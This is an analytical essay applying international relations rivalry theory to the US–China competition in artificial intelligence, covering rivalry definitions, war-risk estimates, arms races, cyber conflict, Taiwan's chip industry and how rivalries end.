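# Rivalry theory and the US–China competition in artificial intelligence

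## How to decide whether the United States and China are rivals

Rivalry theory is a branch of international relations research that studies pairs of states that repeatedly fight, or expect to fight, each other. It tries to explain the relationship between the two states, whereas older work tried to explain individual wars. Scholars call such a pair a dyad, meaning two states treated as one unit of analysis. Writers on artificial intelligence also describe the United States and China as rivals in a race to build advanced AI. Whether the field's findings apply to that race depends on whether the two countries are rivals in the sense researchers used when they collected their cases.

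Rivalry research began with a 1984 survey by Charles Gochman and Zeev Maoz of the militarized interstate disputes since 1816, meaning episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. They found that a few pairs of states produced far more than their share of these disputes. Most pairs never come close to fighting. Later counts show a similar pattern: *Perceptions of Rivalry*, an article on teaching the subject, attributes roughly two-thirds of all interstate disputes to rivals, and *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008) reports that rivals were on opposite sides in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816. But these figures depend on a list of rivals, and researchers have never agreed on how to draw one up. One school counts disputes, while the other identifies the states that leaders regard as threatening competitors.

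### Counting disputes

Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl developed the dispute-based approach during the 1990s and set it out at book length in *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000). Their procedure is nearly mechanical. They start from the list of militarized disputes kept by the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic data collection, and group the disputes by pair of states. They count every pair with at least one dispute as a rivalry, which gives 1,166 rivalries for the years 1816 to 1992. A rivalry is enduring if the pair had at least six disputes over at least twenty years. Sixty-three pairs met this threshold, about one in eighteen, including the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours.

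Researchers need a further rule to decide when a rivalry has ended, because a count of disputes can show that two states have stopped clashing but not that they have made peace. They usually wait for ten to fifteen years without a dispute. Oh (2013), in *Understanding Contemporary Interstate Rivalries*, calls that interval highly arbitrary and asks whether a dispute that breaks out just after it ends begins a new rivalry or shows that the old one never stopped. The question matters a good deal for China and the United States.

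*The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl, 2006) extended the data to 2001 and considered whether disputes were linked, as well as how densely they occurred. Repeated clashes over the same issue therefore belong to one relationship, while an unconnected incident does not. The rule is usually summarized as three or more linked disputes, a much lower threshold than six. Oh counts 115 enduring rivalries in the update, up from 63 in the original, and Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don’t—End*, puts the whole collection at 290 cases.

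The advantage of counting disputes is that anyone can repeat the count. Two researchers who use the same list of disputes and the same threshold will identify the same rivals, without having to judge, for example, what Khrushchev really thought of Kennedy. A sceptic can also check the list and object to a particular entry.

### Asking whom leaders regard as a threat

Thompson (1995) argued that researchers should identify rivalries by the perceptions of decision makers. *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson 2008) develops the idea most fully, examining 173 strategic rivalries across the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A strategic rivalry exists when leaders on each side see the other state as a competitor in the same league, a source of actual or potential military threat, and an enemy. All three conditions must hold at the same time.

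Colaresi and colleagues give the example of France and Germany after 1955. The two compete for leadership in Europe, but neither regards the other as a danger to its security, so they are competitors but not rivals. Israel and Lebanon are not rivals for the opposite reason, that there is a threat but no competition. Israeli leaders may worry about attacks launched from Lebanese soil, but they do not worry much about the Lebanese army, which could do little to stop an Israeli attack. *Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin 2025), which uses the newest version of Thompson's data, adds the example of Estonia and Russia. Estonia may well consider Russia an enemy, but the two are too unequal to be competitors. The paper also stresses that both states must perceive the rivalry.

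Coding by perception is slow work. The researchers read diplomatic histories, government statements and news reports, one dyad at a time, and look for the year in which leaders began to treat the other side as a threatening equal and the year in which they stopped. Where officials within a government disagreed, the coders follow the people who controlled foreign policy. Nothing in the procedure requires a shot, or even a threat of one. What makes a rivalry is the expectation that a persistent quarrel might turn military, and two governments can hold that expectation for decades while deterring each other perfectly well. Garfinkel and colleagues found that 61 percent of the dyads that had a rivalry at some point between 1950 and 2019 never had an active armed conflict. (Conflict here means actual fighting, which is a higher bar than a militarized dispute, so some of those dyads will have threatened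 each other.)

Colaresi and colleagues object to counting disputes because they want to know how rivalries form and why some of them escalate. If two states become rivals only at their sixth dispute, researchers cannot observe a rivalry forming before the fighting starts. Asking whether rivalry leads to disputes also becomes nearly circular, because the disputes are used to identify the rivalry. A threshold is better suited to studying why some states clash more often than others in a given period. Poast (2020), in *Competitors, Adversaries, or Enemies?*, adds that counting excludes cases where deterrence worked, such as two states in an arms race that never fight. Counting can also include the wrong cases. Cox notes that the dataset of Klein and colleagues includes the United States and Haiti, although Washington occupied Haiti for reasons other than feeling threatened by it.

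The objection has force, but perception is also hard to measure reliably. There is no threshold for calling a state an "enemy", and a coder who knows that a war followed may find hostility in the earlier documents more easily. Colaresi and colleagues acknowledge that, in hindsight, one can argue that the Soviet Union was always a weaker competitor than it seemed, but they reply that what counts is how leaders saw it at the time. That rule is right, but it is hard to follow when the archives are closed, as they are for most of what Chinese leaders have said to one another since 1949. Cox requires rivals to be actual threats to one another and not merely to feel threatened, which brings military behaviour back into the definition.

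The repeatability of counts deserves only limited weight, because choosing a counting rule takes judgment, and whether most cases qualify as rivalries depends on that choice. The number of rivalries ranges from 34 to 290 depending on how many disputes a rule requires, over what period, and how the clashes must be linked. Cox reports that Colaresi and colleagues compared six datasets, five built largely on disputes and the sixth their own, and found only 23 cases in all six.

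### The two codings applied to the United States and China

Under the perception-based coding, the United States and China have been rivals twice, from 1949 to 1972 and again from 1996. These dates come from *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*, svmiller's transcription of the appendix to William Thompson and David Dreyer's 2012 handbook of rivalries. TheTRANSCRIPTION gives 2010 as the second rivalry's final year only because the list stops there. Garfinkel and colleagues, using newer data, date the second rivalry from 1996 to the present.

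These dates track changes of outlook more closely than treaties. The Communists won in China in 1949. In 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing, and the two governments began to treat the Soviet Union as the larger problem. *What is Strategic Rivalry?* (Echevarria 2026), an essay by a professor at the US Army War College, describes 1972 as the normalization of diplomatic relations, but formal relations came only in 1979. The visit is the better marker for researchers who code rivalries by perception, since leaders had changed their minds about each other well before they established formal relations. The restart in 1996 coincides with a crisis over Taiwan, in which China fired missiles into the waters near the island and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

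The dispute-based answer is messier. For the early period the famous episodes are these:

- the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other from late 1950 to 1953
- the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958
- several incidents during the Vietnam War in which China shot down American aircraft that had entered its airspace

A coded list would be longer than this, because a threat or a show of force is enough for an entry, so the requirement of six disputes is fairly easy to meet. The twenty-year requirement is harder. The period from the Chinese intervention in Korea to the last of the Vietnam-era incidents is a little under two decades, so the result depends on which minor episodes the coders accept at either end. It is strange that two countries that fought a major war, and then came close to another over Taiwan, should depend on their smallest incidents to qualify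 as rivals.

If no dispute falls between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, the gap is well over fifteen years, so the earlier case ends and the count restarts with the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. The best-known later episodes are the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001, the harassment of the American survey ship *Impeccable* by Chinese vessels in 2009, and the Chinese navy's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016, which bring the total to four. Lesser confrontations in the South China Sea and around Taiwan could plausibly supply the rest of the required disputes, but someone would have to check them one by one. Even if they did, the twenty-year condition means that the two countries could not have become an enduring rivalry again before about 2015, whereas Thompson codes them as rivals nineteen years earlier. The original dispute-based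 data end in 1992 and the update ends in 2001, so neither could have recorded a new enduring rivalry that began in the 1990s.

The same record can be read another way, which goes back to Oh's question. The crises of 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96 were all about Taiwan, so a coder who takes linked conflict seriously could treat them as episodes in a single quarrel with a long pause in the middle. The dyad would then have one rivalry dating from around 1949 instead of two. This reading seems defensible, but it implies that the rivalry persisted through the 1980s, when the two governments were cooperating against Moscow, and most people who lived through that decade would find this odd.

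A claim that the two countries "have been rivals since 1949", "since 1996" or "only recently" may be correct under one rule and wrong under another. The perception-based coding is more useful for reasoning about the situation in 2026 because it can identify a rivalry early, whereas the classic threshold requires two decades of clashes. However, its accuracy depends on how well someone has judged the way the two governments see each other.

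### What the quarrel is about

Thompson and his collaborators also sort rivalries by what the two sides contest. Spatial issues concern control of territory, while positional issues concern influence and rank in a region or the world. The other two categories are ideological and interventionary (states meddling in each other's internal affairs). A rivalry can fall into several categories. Of the 197 rivalries in the handbook, 89 are primarily spatial and 65 primarily positional.

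Thompson and Dreyer classify the US–China rivalry of 1949–1972 as primarily ideological and secondarily positional, and the one that began in 1996 as only positional. Taiwan is the place where a war between the two countries is easiest to imagine, but Thompson and Dreyer put the territorial dispute in a separate rivalry between China and Taiwan, which dates from 1949 and has positional, spatial and ideological components. The United States does not claim the island. On this reading, the United States and China are competing over who sets the terms in East Asia, and Taiwan matters between them because the outcome depends so much on it.

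Echevarria treats the two kinds of issue as intertwined because Beijing could raise its regional and global standing by seizing Taiwan. He is right about the politics, but the classification is still useful because it separates a dispute that the United States is a party to from one that it might join. The claim that the rivalry lacks an ideological component is more doubtful. Poast observed in 2020 that advisers in both American parties were calling for a coalition of democracies, with China as the obvious reason. Ideology therefore seems to be at least a secondary issue, even if rank remains the main one.

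### Does the perception still hold?

Coding rivalries by perception requires periodic updates because perceptions change. Recent American strategy documents differ slightly in how they describe China. Echevarria (2026) reports in *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* that the National Security Strategy of 2025 identifies China as an economic competitor. Taken alone, that phrase would put China roughly where Japan stood in the 1980s, when Americans worried about Japanese industry but not about a Japanese attack. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 goes further, according to Echevarria, by treating China as a rising economic and military challenger against which the United States must keep a "favorable balance of military power". A government that plans its forces around another state regards that state as a potential military threat, whatever term it uses, so the conditions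 of competition and threat are both met.

Neither description uses the word "enemy", which Poast and Thompson use differently. Poast considered whether China was a competitor, an adversary or an enemy, and chose "adversary", partly because compromise still seemed possible and partly because military competition was not yet the core of the relationship. I think his apparent disagreement with Thompson's coding is mostly about words. By "enemy", Poast means a state that must be defeated and cannot be compromised with, while Thompson, as Poast explains, means a state that leaders perceive as militarily threatening. China can therefore be an enemy in Thompson's sense without being one in Poast's.

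The definition requires both governments to see a threat, so Chinese views matter as much as American ones. Chinese officials publicly reject the label. Xi Jinping told the American secretary of state in April 2024 that the two countries should be partners, not rivals. A year earlier, however, he had accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. *Stabilizing US China Rivalry*, a study that drew on pairs of American and Chinese scholars, starts from the proposition that each country believes the other aims to undermine its power. Thompson's test is what leaders believe about the other side's intentions and capabilities, not whether both governments call themselves rivals, so the two countries very probably meet it. Warmer language at the 2026 summits is some evidence against rivalry, but it would be strong evidence only if military planning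 also changed.

The answer is less certain when writers mix the definitions. Echevarria (2026), in *Strategic Rivalries*, says that the disputes between the United States and China fit either school's definition. That holds only because he summarises Diehl and Goertz as requiring an expectation of future conflict, whereas their coding rule requires six actual disputes over twenty years. Elsewhere he describes rivals as states that wage serial wars, hot or cold, against each other. This describes India and Pakistan reasonably well, but not strategic rivalries in general, since 61 percent of dyads never had an active conflict.

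A more common mistake is to call any competition a rivalry. The United States competes with its allies over aircraft sales, investment and much else, and nobody infers that it may go to war with them. The figures on rivals and war come from pairs of countries that researchers selected because their leaders feared an attack or their forces had already clashed, so they don't cover countries that merely want to sell more of the same product. An American company and a Chinese company trying to build the better AI model are competitors in this ordinary sense. Their contest is evidence of a strategic rivalry only if the two governments treat the result as part of a military threat.

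## What rivalry implies for the risk of war and for an AI arms race

The finding that rivals fight most wars has been used in arguments about American defence policy. Echevarria attributes roughly 80 percent of history's wars to rivals and concludes that the United States should size its forces around China, Russia and Iran. The figure is suited to that purpose because it indicates whom a country would probably fight if it went to war. It does not measure how likely a war is, and anyone who reads it that way will greatly overestimate the danger.

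### The share of wars that rivals fight

In a 1992 article, Goertz and Diehl compared enduring rivalries with isolated conflicts and with proto-rivalries, meaning pairs of states that clashed repeatedly but not often or long enough to count as enduring. They estimated that enduring rivals had fought more than half of the interstate wars since 1816. At the extreme, a pair in an enduring rivalry was almost eight times as likely to go to war as a pair in an isolated conflict.

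That comparison is between pairs of states, and enduring rivals have many disputes, each of which could become a war. The difference per dispute is much smaller. *The Structure of International Conflict Management*, by Bercovitch and Regan, which lists China and the United States as an enduring conflict from 1949 to 1969, reports that a dispute between enduring rivals is twice as likely as other disputes to become a full-scale war. Even that may be too high, because the paper also reports that enduring rivals had about 45 percent of disputes and half of the wars, which would make their disputes only about 1.2 times as likely to escalate. On either figure, much of the eightfold difference comes from rivals having more disputes.

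The share is higher for strategic rivals, at 58 of 75 wars, or 77 percent. The gap arises mostly because researchers define rivalry differently. Two states that fight a war at their second dispute and then settle their quarrel never become enduring rivals, so their war is left out of that total, but Thompson's coding could include it. In The Strategy Bridge's *Great Strategic Rivalries*, adding the wars between proto-rivals raises the share from over half to over 80 percent. Echevarria's figure is therefore in line with the broader counts, although those counts begin only in the early nineteenth century.

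### The chance that a given rivalry leads to war

To estimate a yearly risk, one has to count the years in which rivals stayed at peace as well as the wars. Dreyer (2008), in *The Dynamics of International Rivalry*, studied 173 strategic rivalries between 1816 and 2000 one year at a time, and his main statistical model covers 5,112 rivalry-years. Dividing the 58 wars by that number gives a rough rate:

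58 wars ÷ 5,112 rivalry-years ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1 percent a year

The records show about one war for every 88 years of rivalry, or a yearly risk of about 1.13 percent. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one war in ten years would be 1 − (1 − 0.0113)¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Over thirty years it would be about 29 percent. Rivalries account for 77 percent of the wars in the same records, even though the yearly risk is this low.

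The estimate is probably too low for a single pair, because a world war counts once among the 58 even though it involves fighting between several pairs of rivals. Doubling the yearly rate to allow for this would raise the ten-year figure to about 20 percent. The true correction could be larger, but it would have to be huge to bring the yearly risk near 77 percent.

Rivals are still far more dangerous than other states. In a given year, war occurs in only around one in 14,000 pairs of states, so the rough rate for rivals is more than 150 times the average. (The average includes pairs such as Bolivia and Burundi, which have neither a reason to fight nor any practical way of doing it.)

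The current rivalry between the United States and China, dated from 1996, has lasted thirty years without a war. At the average rate of war, about seven in ten rivalries would go that long without one, so the peace is only weak evidence that this rivalry is unusually safe. The average is a starting point rather than a forecast, because it combines neighbours with states an ocean apart, and most of the period it covers came before nuclear weapons. Studies of escalation suggest what might raise or lower the risk from there.

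### Repeated crises and accumulating quarrels

In *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, Colaresi and Thompson (2002) added rivalry to an existing model of how international crises turn into wars. They found that rivalry makes escalation more likely and changes how much other factors matter, including the balance of capabilities and the number of states involved. One reason may be that governments conclude from earlier crises that they should take a harder line. Bercovitch and Regan cite research by Leng, who found that states in repeated conflicts use more coercive methods each time conflict recurs.

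AI could contribute to this process by causing new crises, for example over the theft of a laboratory's most capable model or the discovery of a secret military project. This is an inference, since none of these studies included a crisis over AI.

Dreyer examined a slower process, in which rivals that begin with one quarrel acquire others. In his main example, the rivalry between China and Vietnam began over islands in the South China Sea and territory in the Gulf of Tonkin. In 1977 China came to see Vietnam's involvement in Cambodia as a threat to its regional position, and in 1978 it began to protest Vietnam's treatment of ethnic Chinese. The two countries went to war in 1979. Dreyer argues that hostility over the first issue made the later ones look threatening. Vietnam had a large Chinese minority before the rivalry, but its leaders now saw it as a danger to internal security.

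He then tested the idea on all 173 rivalries. For each year he recorded whether the two states were contesting spatial, positional, ideological or identity issues, the last of these being quarrels over ethnicity or religion. The outcome was militarized conflict, which he counted only if both sides at least displayed force. His model gives these yearly probabilities:

| Issues in dispute | Chance when absent | Chance when present |
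|---|---|---|
| Positional | 13% | 19% |
| Spatial | 10% | 20% |
| Identity | 14% | 29% |
| Ideological | 14% | 43% |
| Positional and ideological | 14% | 49% |
| Spatial, positional and ideological | 15% | 66% |
| Spatial, positional and identity | 13% | 88% |

Adding a second type of issue raises the probability of conflict by about 23 percentage points, and a third type adds about 17 more. A display of force by each side is enough to count as conflict, so these are not probabilities of war.

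Competition over AI does not by itself justify adding 23 points for Washington and Beijing. A contest over who leads in AI is about rank, which makes it a positional issue, and the two countries already had one. Dreyer counted types of issue, not separate quarrels, so his figures don't estimate the effect of a second positional quarrel. AI would raise the count only if it brought in another type. The most likely is ideology, because each government could come to see the other's AI as a means of spreading its political system. A coder who accepted that ideology already divides the two countries would put them in the row with a 49 percent chance, with or without AI.

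There are also reasons to use the table cautiously. The model fits the data weakly. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit that runs from zero to one, is about 0.07, so factors outside the model account for most of the difference between violent years and quiet ones. Diehl and Goertz argue instead that a rivalry settles early at a basic level of hostility and stays near it until an outside shock changes it. If they are right, a new quarrel over AI would change little. Dreyer acknowledges some evidence for their view but finds that his own results fit a gradual build-up better. However, the China–Vietnam case also shows that hostility can create issues, which makes it hard to tell how much the issues themselves add.

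### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Territory matters most in combination with other conditions. PoliSciData's *Contested Territory and Rivalry Often Begin Together, Raising Risk of MIDs* summarizes a 2006 study in which Rasler and Thompson found that the combination of contested territory, a shared border and an existing strategic rivalry best explained disputes and wars. The result held when they accounted for the states' political systems and whether either state was a major power.

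The United States and China are rivals, but they share no border and neither claims land that the other holds. China and Taiwan come much closer to combining rivalry, a shared border and a territorial dispute, though a narrow strait separates them. The finding therefore applies to the United States only indirectly, through its support for Taiwan. Territory is central to wars between two states, but Colaresi and colleagues suggest that wars among several states may depend on the positional rivalries and alliances around the territory in question. A war over Taiwan that drew in the United States would fit that pattern well.

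This dispute matters for AI because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the Nvidia processors that American companies use to train their models, and most of its leading factories are on the island. A blockade or invasion could severely slow American AI development. The United States therefore probably has more to lose from a war over Taiwan than it once did, and may be more willing to fight in one.

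The effect on China is harder to judge. Beijing's claim to Taiwan dates from 1949, long before the island made chips, so AI did not create the motive for an invasion. An invading army would also be unlikely to capture a working industry, because the factories need foreign machines, imported materials and the cooperation of their engineers. China's dependence on chips from Taiwan gives it a reason not to put them at risk, but American export controls weaken that reason by limiting what China can buy. Chips have clearly made a war over Taiwan more damaging. Whether they have made one more likely depends on whether Beijing is deterred more by the fear of losing them than it is tempted by the hope of denying them to the United States.

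### Outbidding at home

Domestic politics can keep a rivalry going even when leaders would prefer to calm it. In his 2005 book *Scare Tactics*, Colaresi developed the idea of outbidding, in which politicians compete to appear tougher on the rival. A leader who offers a concession gives opponents a chance to call it weak. Leaders who expect that attack stop making offers, and the rival government sees only the hard line and responds to it.

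American arguments about AI have some of these features. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies use the fear of China as a reason to avoid regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and its proponents warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. OpenAI also told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

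Calling this outbidding is an inference, and the fit is imperfect. The moratorium targeted American state legislatures, and its supporters did not need to accuse anyone of offering China a concession. Abiri gives a simpler explanation, that companies prefer freedom from oversight and politicians prefer simple stories. Congress also failed to enact the measure, so the warning about China was not enough to pass it. Better evidence would be a case in which officials wanted an agreement with China on AI but dropped it because they feared looking soft. That would show domestic competition changing policy toward the rival, which is the effect the theory describes.

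### Whether arms races add to the danger

Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether arms races lead to war, and the early evidence was limited. In one set of 86 cases that Diehl examined in 1983, three of the 13 with an arms race ended in war (23 percent), compared with nine of the 73 without one (12 percent). With so few cases, chance could easily account for the difference. Susan Sample later compared several measures and datasets and found that disputes were more likely to become wars when an arms race was under way. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to establish whether the relationship was direct, indirect or spurious, as it would be if hostility caused both the arms race and the war.

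*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison 2005) is the most useful attempt to establish whether arms races deter conflict or make it more likely. Earlier researchers had started from disputes, so they could not see arms races that prevented one. Gibler and colleagues identified arms races independently of disputes, then compared strategic rivals that were in arms races with those that were not, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars. To allow for the possibility that hostility explained both, Gibler and colleagues also used a model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps. They still found no sign of deterrence.

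So arms races seem to help predict war even after accounting for rivalry, but it is less clear that they make war more likely. Some rivals are more hostile than others, and a statistical model can correct only for the hostility that researchers have measured. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* makes this concern more serious, because it identifies territorial rivalries as one of the settings where arms races are most likely. Contested territory also makes war more likely, so it could produce much of the association between arms races and war.

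The same objection applies to rivalry itself. Hostility may lead researchers to label two states as rivals and also lead those states to fight. Colaresi and colleagues concede that it is difficult to establish whether rivalries are more likely to escalate than other relationships, but they argue that rivalry does distinguish dangerous pairs of states from safe ones. The objection matters little to forecasters, because rivalry can be a good warning sign of war even if it is only a symptom of hostility. But it matters a great deal to a government choosing a policy, because if hostility is the underlying cause, an agreement to slow AI development would do little to prevent war unless it also made the two governments less hostile.

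Unlike the conventional weapons in these studies, much of AI is built by companies for customers, so spending on it would rise even if the two governments got on well. A surge in data centres is therefore a much weaker sign of hostility than a surge in missile production. If arms races predict war only because they reveal hostility, the AI race should worry people less than an equally expensive naval race. But if arms races cause war by frightening the other side, the commercial motive offers little reassurance, because Chinese planners have to consider what American systems could do, not just why someone built them. The argument also assumes that China is racing, which some analysts dispute.

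A common argument for racing is that a large American lead would deter China, but the historical evidence gives it little support. In addition to the result of Gibler and colleagues, the economists Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains in deterrence. A decisive AI lead might work differently, but the history of arms races cannot establish that it would.

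### What rivals have done with cyber weapons

Cyber conflict is the nearest thing to a test of rivalry theory on a digital technology. In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) collected every cyber incident they could find between rival states in those years, 110 in total, and grouped them into 45 disputes. Only 20 of 126 active rivals had engaged in cyber conflict, and the attacks were mostly limited in scale. Most of the disputes were between states in the same region, even though distance hardly limits hacking. They concluded that rivals were showing restraint, contrary to widespread predictions of cyberwar.

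The attacks also seem to have done little to relations between the states involved. In early results on the blog Duck of Minerva, the researchers reported that cyber incidents generally had no statistically significant effect on how rivals treated each other. Denial-of-service attacks did make relations worse, which was surprising because they flood a website with traffic and usually do little lasting damage. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) looked at cyber attacks during the wars in Ukraine and Syria. Hackers in Ukraine had difficulty even responding to events on the battlefield, and the timing of cyber actions in Syria was unrelated to the fighting.

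Newer data cover many more incidents. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* announced a version of the rivals dataset covering 2000 to 2020, and EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC's dataset is not limited to rival states, so the difference between its total and the earlier 110 does not show that rivals abandoned restraint. More incidents would not necessarily mean escalation either. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) notes that researchers often use incident counts as a substitute for escalation and rarely measure escalation itself with transparent, reproducible rules.

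Whether the restraint of 2001–2011 is reassuring about AI depends on why rivals held back. If they feared that a cyber attack would start a war, that fear should still restrain them once AI systems can carry out the attack. If they held back because cyber attacks achieved so little, better tools would remove that reason. The weak results in Ukraine and Syria make this second, more worrying explanation at least plausible.

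## How rivalries end and what that implies for AI policy

Restraint can keep a rivalry from turning violent, but it does not end it. A government that expects a rivalry to last until one side can no longer compete has a reason to hold back the other side's AI industry, while one that expects to negotiate an end has a reason to avoid measures that the other side would see as an attempt to cripple it.

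A rivalry's termination is the point at which a pair of states stops meeting the definition of rivals. Researchers who identify rivalries by counting disputes usually wait for a long quiet period before declaring one over. Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, argues that this gives the wrong date for most rivalries because it does not show when the two states resolved their disagreements. He proposes looking at public documents as well as the absence of disputes. The United States and China probably did not meet this demanding standard the one time they stopped being rivals.

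### Political shocks and what has to follow them

Diehl and Goertz explain how rivalries end with an idea from evolutionary biology, punctuated equilibrium, in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly. Hostility between rivals becomes routine because armies plan for the other side, budgets depend on those plans, and voters come to expect them. Ordinary diplomacy rarely disturbs this routine, but a political shock can, such as a world war, a sharp change in the balance of power, a civil war or a change of regime. Diehl and Goertz consider a shock close to necessary for a rivalry to end, but not sufficient. For example, Egypt and Syria both fought Israel in 1973, but only Egypt made peace.

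Shocks are common, which weakens this account. Researchers who accept any large upheaval in the years before a rivalry ended will usually find one, so they also need to know how often rivalries continued after similar upheavals. Bennett later tested shocks alongside other explanations in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, which estimates how the chance of termination changes over the life of 63 enduring rivalries. Domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issues affected how long rivalries lasted, so shocks are at most part of the explanation.

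*How Rivalries End* (Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly, 2013) also treats a shock as the starting point, but adds what has to happen afterwards. First, the shock makes the existing policy look too costly or mistaken. Leaders then change their expectations of the rival, for example by deciding that it no longer intends to attack. One side makes a conciliatory move and the other reciprocates. Finally, further rewards reinforce the new relationship, so that it can survive setbacks and opposition at home. The process can fail at any step, which would explain why the same war led to peace for one of Israel's enemies and not for the other.

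Both accounts imply that a series of friendly meetings is unlikely to end a rivalry without a shock. Diehl and Goertz say relatively little about what governments can do once a shock arrives, whereas Rasler and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether leaders notice the opening and respond to each other.

### The thaw between the United States and China

The thaw of 1969–1972 fits the longer model well. The main shock came in March 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, raising the possibility of a larger war. The United States was looking for a way out of Vietnam and had a new president. Mao asked four senior marshals to reassess China's position, and they concluded that the Soviet Union was a greater threat than the United States.

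The first conciliatory moves were small. In 1969 the United States relaxed restrictions on travel and trade and scaled back its naval patrol in the Taiwan Strait, while China released American yachtsmen who had strayed into its waters. China cancelled a round of talks when American forces entered Cambodia in 1970, but Henry Kissinger visited Beijing little more than a year later, and Nixon followed in February 1972. The two countries opened liaison offices in 1973 and later monitored Soviet missile tests together from stations in western China.

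In the communiqué that ended Nixon's visit, the United States and China each stated their own position on Taiwan and agreed to live with the difference. Thompson still codes the rivalry as ending in 1972, but by Bennett's standard it is hard to say that it ended at all. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed their shared enemy, and within five years the two countries were in a crisis over Taiwan.

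The thaw shows that the United States and China can stop being rivals without either side being defeated and without resolving their hardest dispute. But they did so because both feared a third country, and there is no obvious equivalent in 2026. The shared danger of losing control of advanced AI could conceivably have the same effect, but neither government yet treats it as more urgent than the threat from the other.

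### How 139 rivalries ended

In March 2026, Echevarria used *How Rivalries End* to count how 139 rivalries since 1815 ended. In 62 of them (45 percent), one side lost its capacity to compete. In 76 (55 percent), the two sides de-escalated while both could still compete. In 48 of the cases where one side dropped out, it did so because of military defeat or a political or economic collapse brought on by the long struggle. In another 15, one side accepted that the other was superior and gave up to avoid a war.

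These figures are off by one case. Adding 48 and 15 gives 63, not 62, and adding 62 and 76 gives 138, not 139. If the 62 should be 63, both sums are correct. In April, however, Echevarria gave the number of voluntary concessions as 14, which agrees with 62 but implies a total of 138. The discrepancy does not affect any conclusion.

How to classify the voluntary concessions matters much more. Echevarria describes the odds of a peaceful ending as little better than a coin toss, which is true if "peaceful" means that neither side lost. But a state that gives up in order to avoid a war has also ended the rivalry peacefully. Counting those cases changes the result:

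- de-escalation only: 76 ÷ 139 ≈ 55 percent
- de-escalation and voluntary concession: (76 + 15) ÷ 139 ≈ 65 percent

The share of rivalries that ended without a war is also about 65 percent when calculated with 14 concessions and a total of 138. The true share is probably higher, because the remaining 48 cases include collapses as well as military defeats. The Soviet Union, for example, lost its capacity to compete with the United States without the two armies ever fighting a war.

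These percentages cover only rivalries that have ended, so they are not the chance that a current rivalry will end peacefully. They also leave out what happened afterward. Echevarria compares the US–China de-escalation, which lasted twenty-four years, to a disease in remission, and dates a renewed American rivalry with Russia from 2007, only sixteen years after the Soviet collapse. Two cases prove very little, but they do not suggest that outlasting a rival brings a more durable peace than reaching an understanding with it.

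### Closing off a rival's options

Echevarria concludes from this record that the United States should try to win its rivalries, and proposes "strategic preclusion", which means closing off an opponent's options before it can use them. This is more active than Cold War containment and need not involve force. A government could restrict a rival's access to critical minerals or trade routes, or invest so effectively that the rival falls behind in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

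The recommendation depends partly on how Echevarria defines rivalry. He says rivals care more about weakening the other state's ability to compete than about their other interests, and have little regard for bargaining. Thompson's definition does not require either side to have that aim. A government that accepts Echevarria's definition has therefore already assumed that bargaining will achieve little. But his figures fit that assumption poorly, since more than half of the rivalries ended with both sides still able to compete.

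American controls on advanced chips are the clearest example of preclusion in AI, although they began well before Echevarria wrote about it. Washington hopes to limit the models Chinese companies can train by limiting the chips they can buy. This could slow Chinese AI considerably without ending the rivalry, because China's position as a competitor also depends on its economy, its navy and its nuclear weapons. Echevarria does not identify a past rivalry that ended because one side fell behind in a technology.

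He acknowledges two of the risks, that a rival that loses too much of its capacity too quickly may go to war and that any thinking rival will develop countermeasures. China's efforts to build its own chip industry are such a countermeasure. If they succeed, the United States will have lost both a market and a source of leverage because of the controls.

A narrower case for the controls doesn't depend on how rivalries end. Even a temporary lead could be useful, for example if it gave American defenders time to fix software weaknesses before Chinese models could exploit them. An official can support the controls for that reason without expecting them to force China out of the competition. This case also allows for relaxing the controls later, whereas a strategy of preclusion gives a government little reason ever to do so.

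### Whether the rivalry can be stabilized

Mazarr, Charap and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, have argued for a stable rivalry, a more modest goal than victory or friendship. Their *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (2021) examined what makes a rivalry between major powers stable. When they presented the work, they described a stable rivalry as one in which both sides can absorb shocks and stress, according to NSI's *Stabilizing Great Power Rivalries* (2022). They therefore treat a shock mainly as a danger to survive, whereas Diehl and Goertz treat it as an opportunity to end a rivalry.

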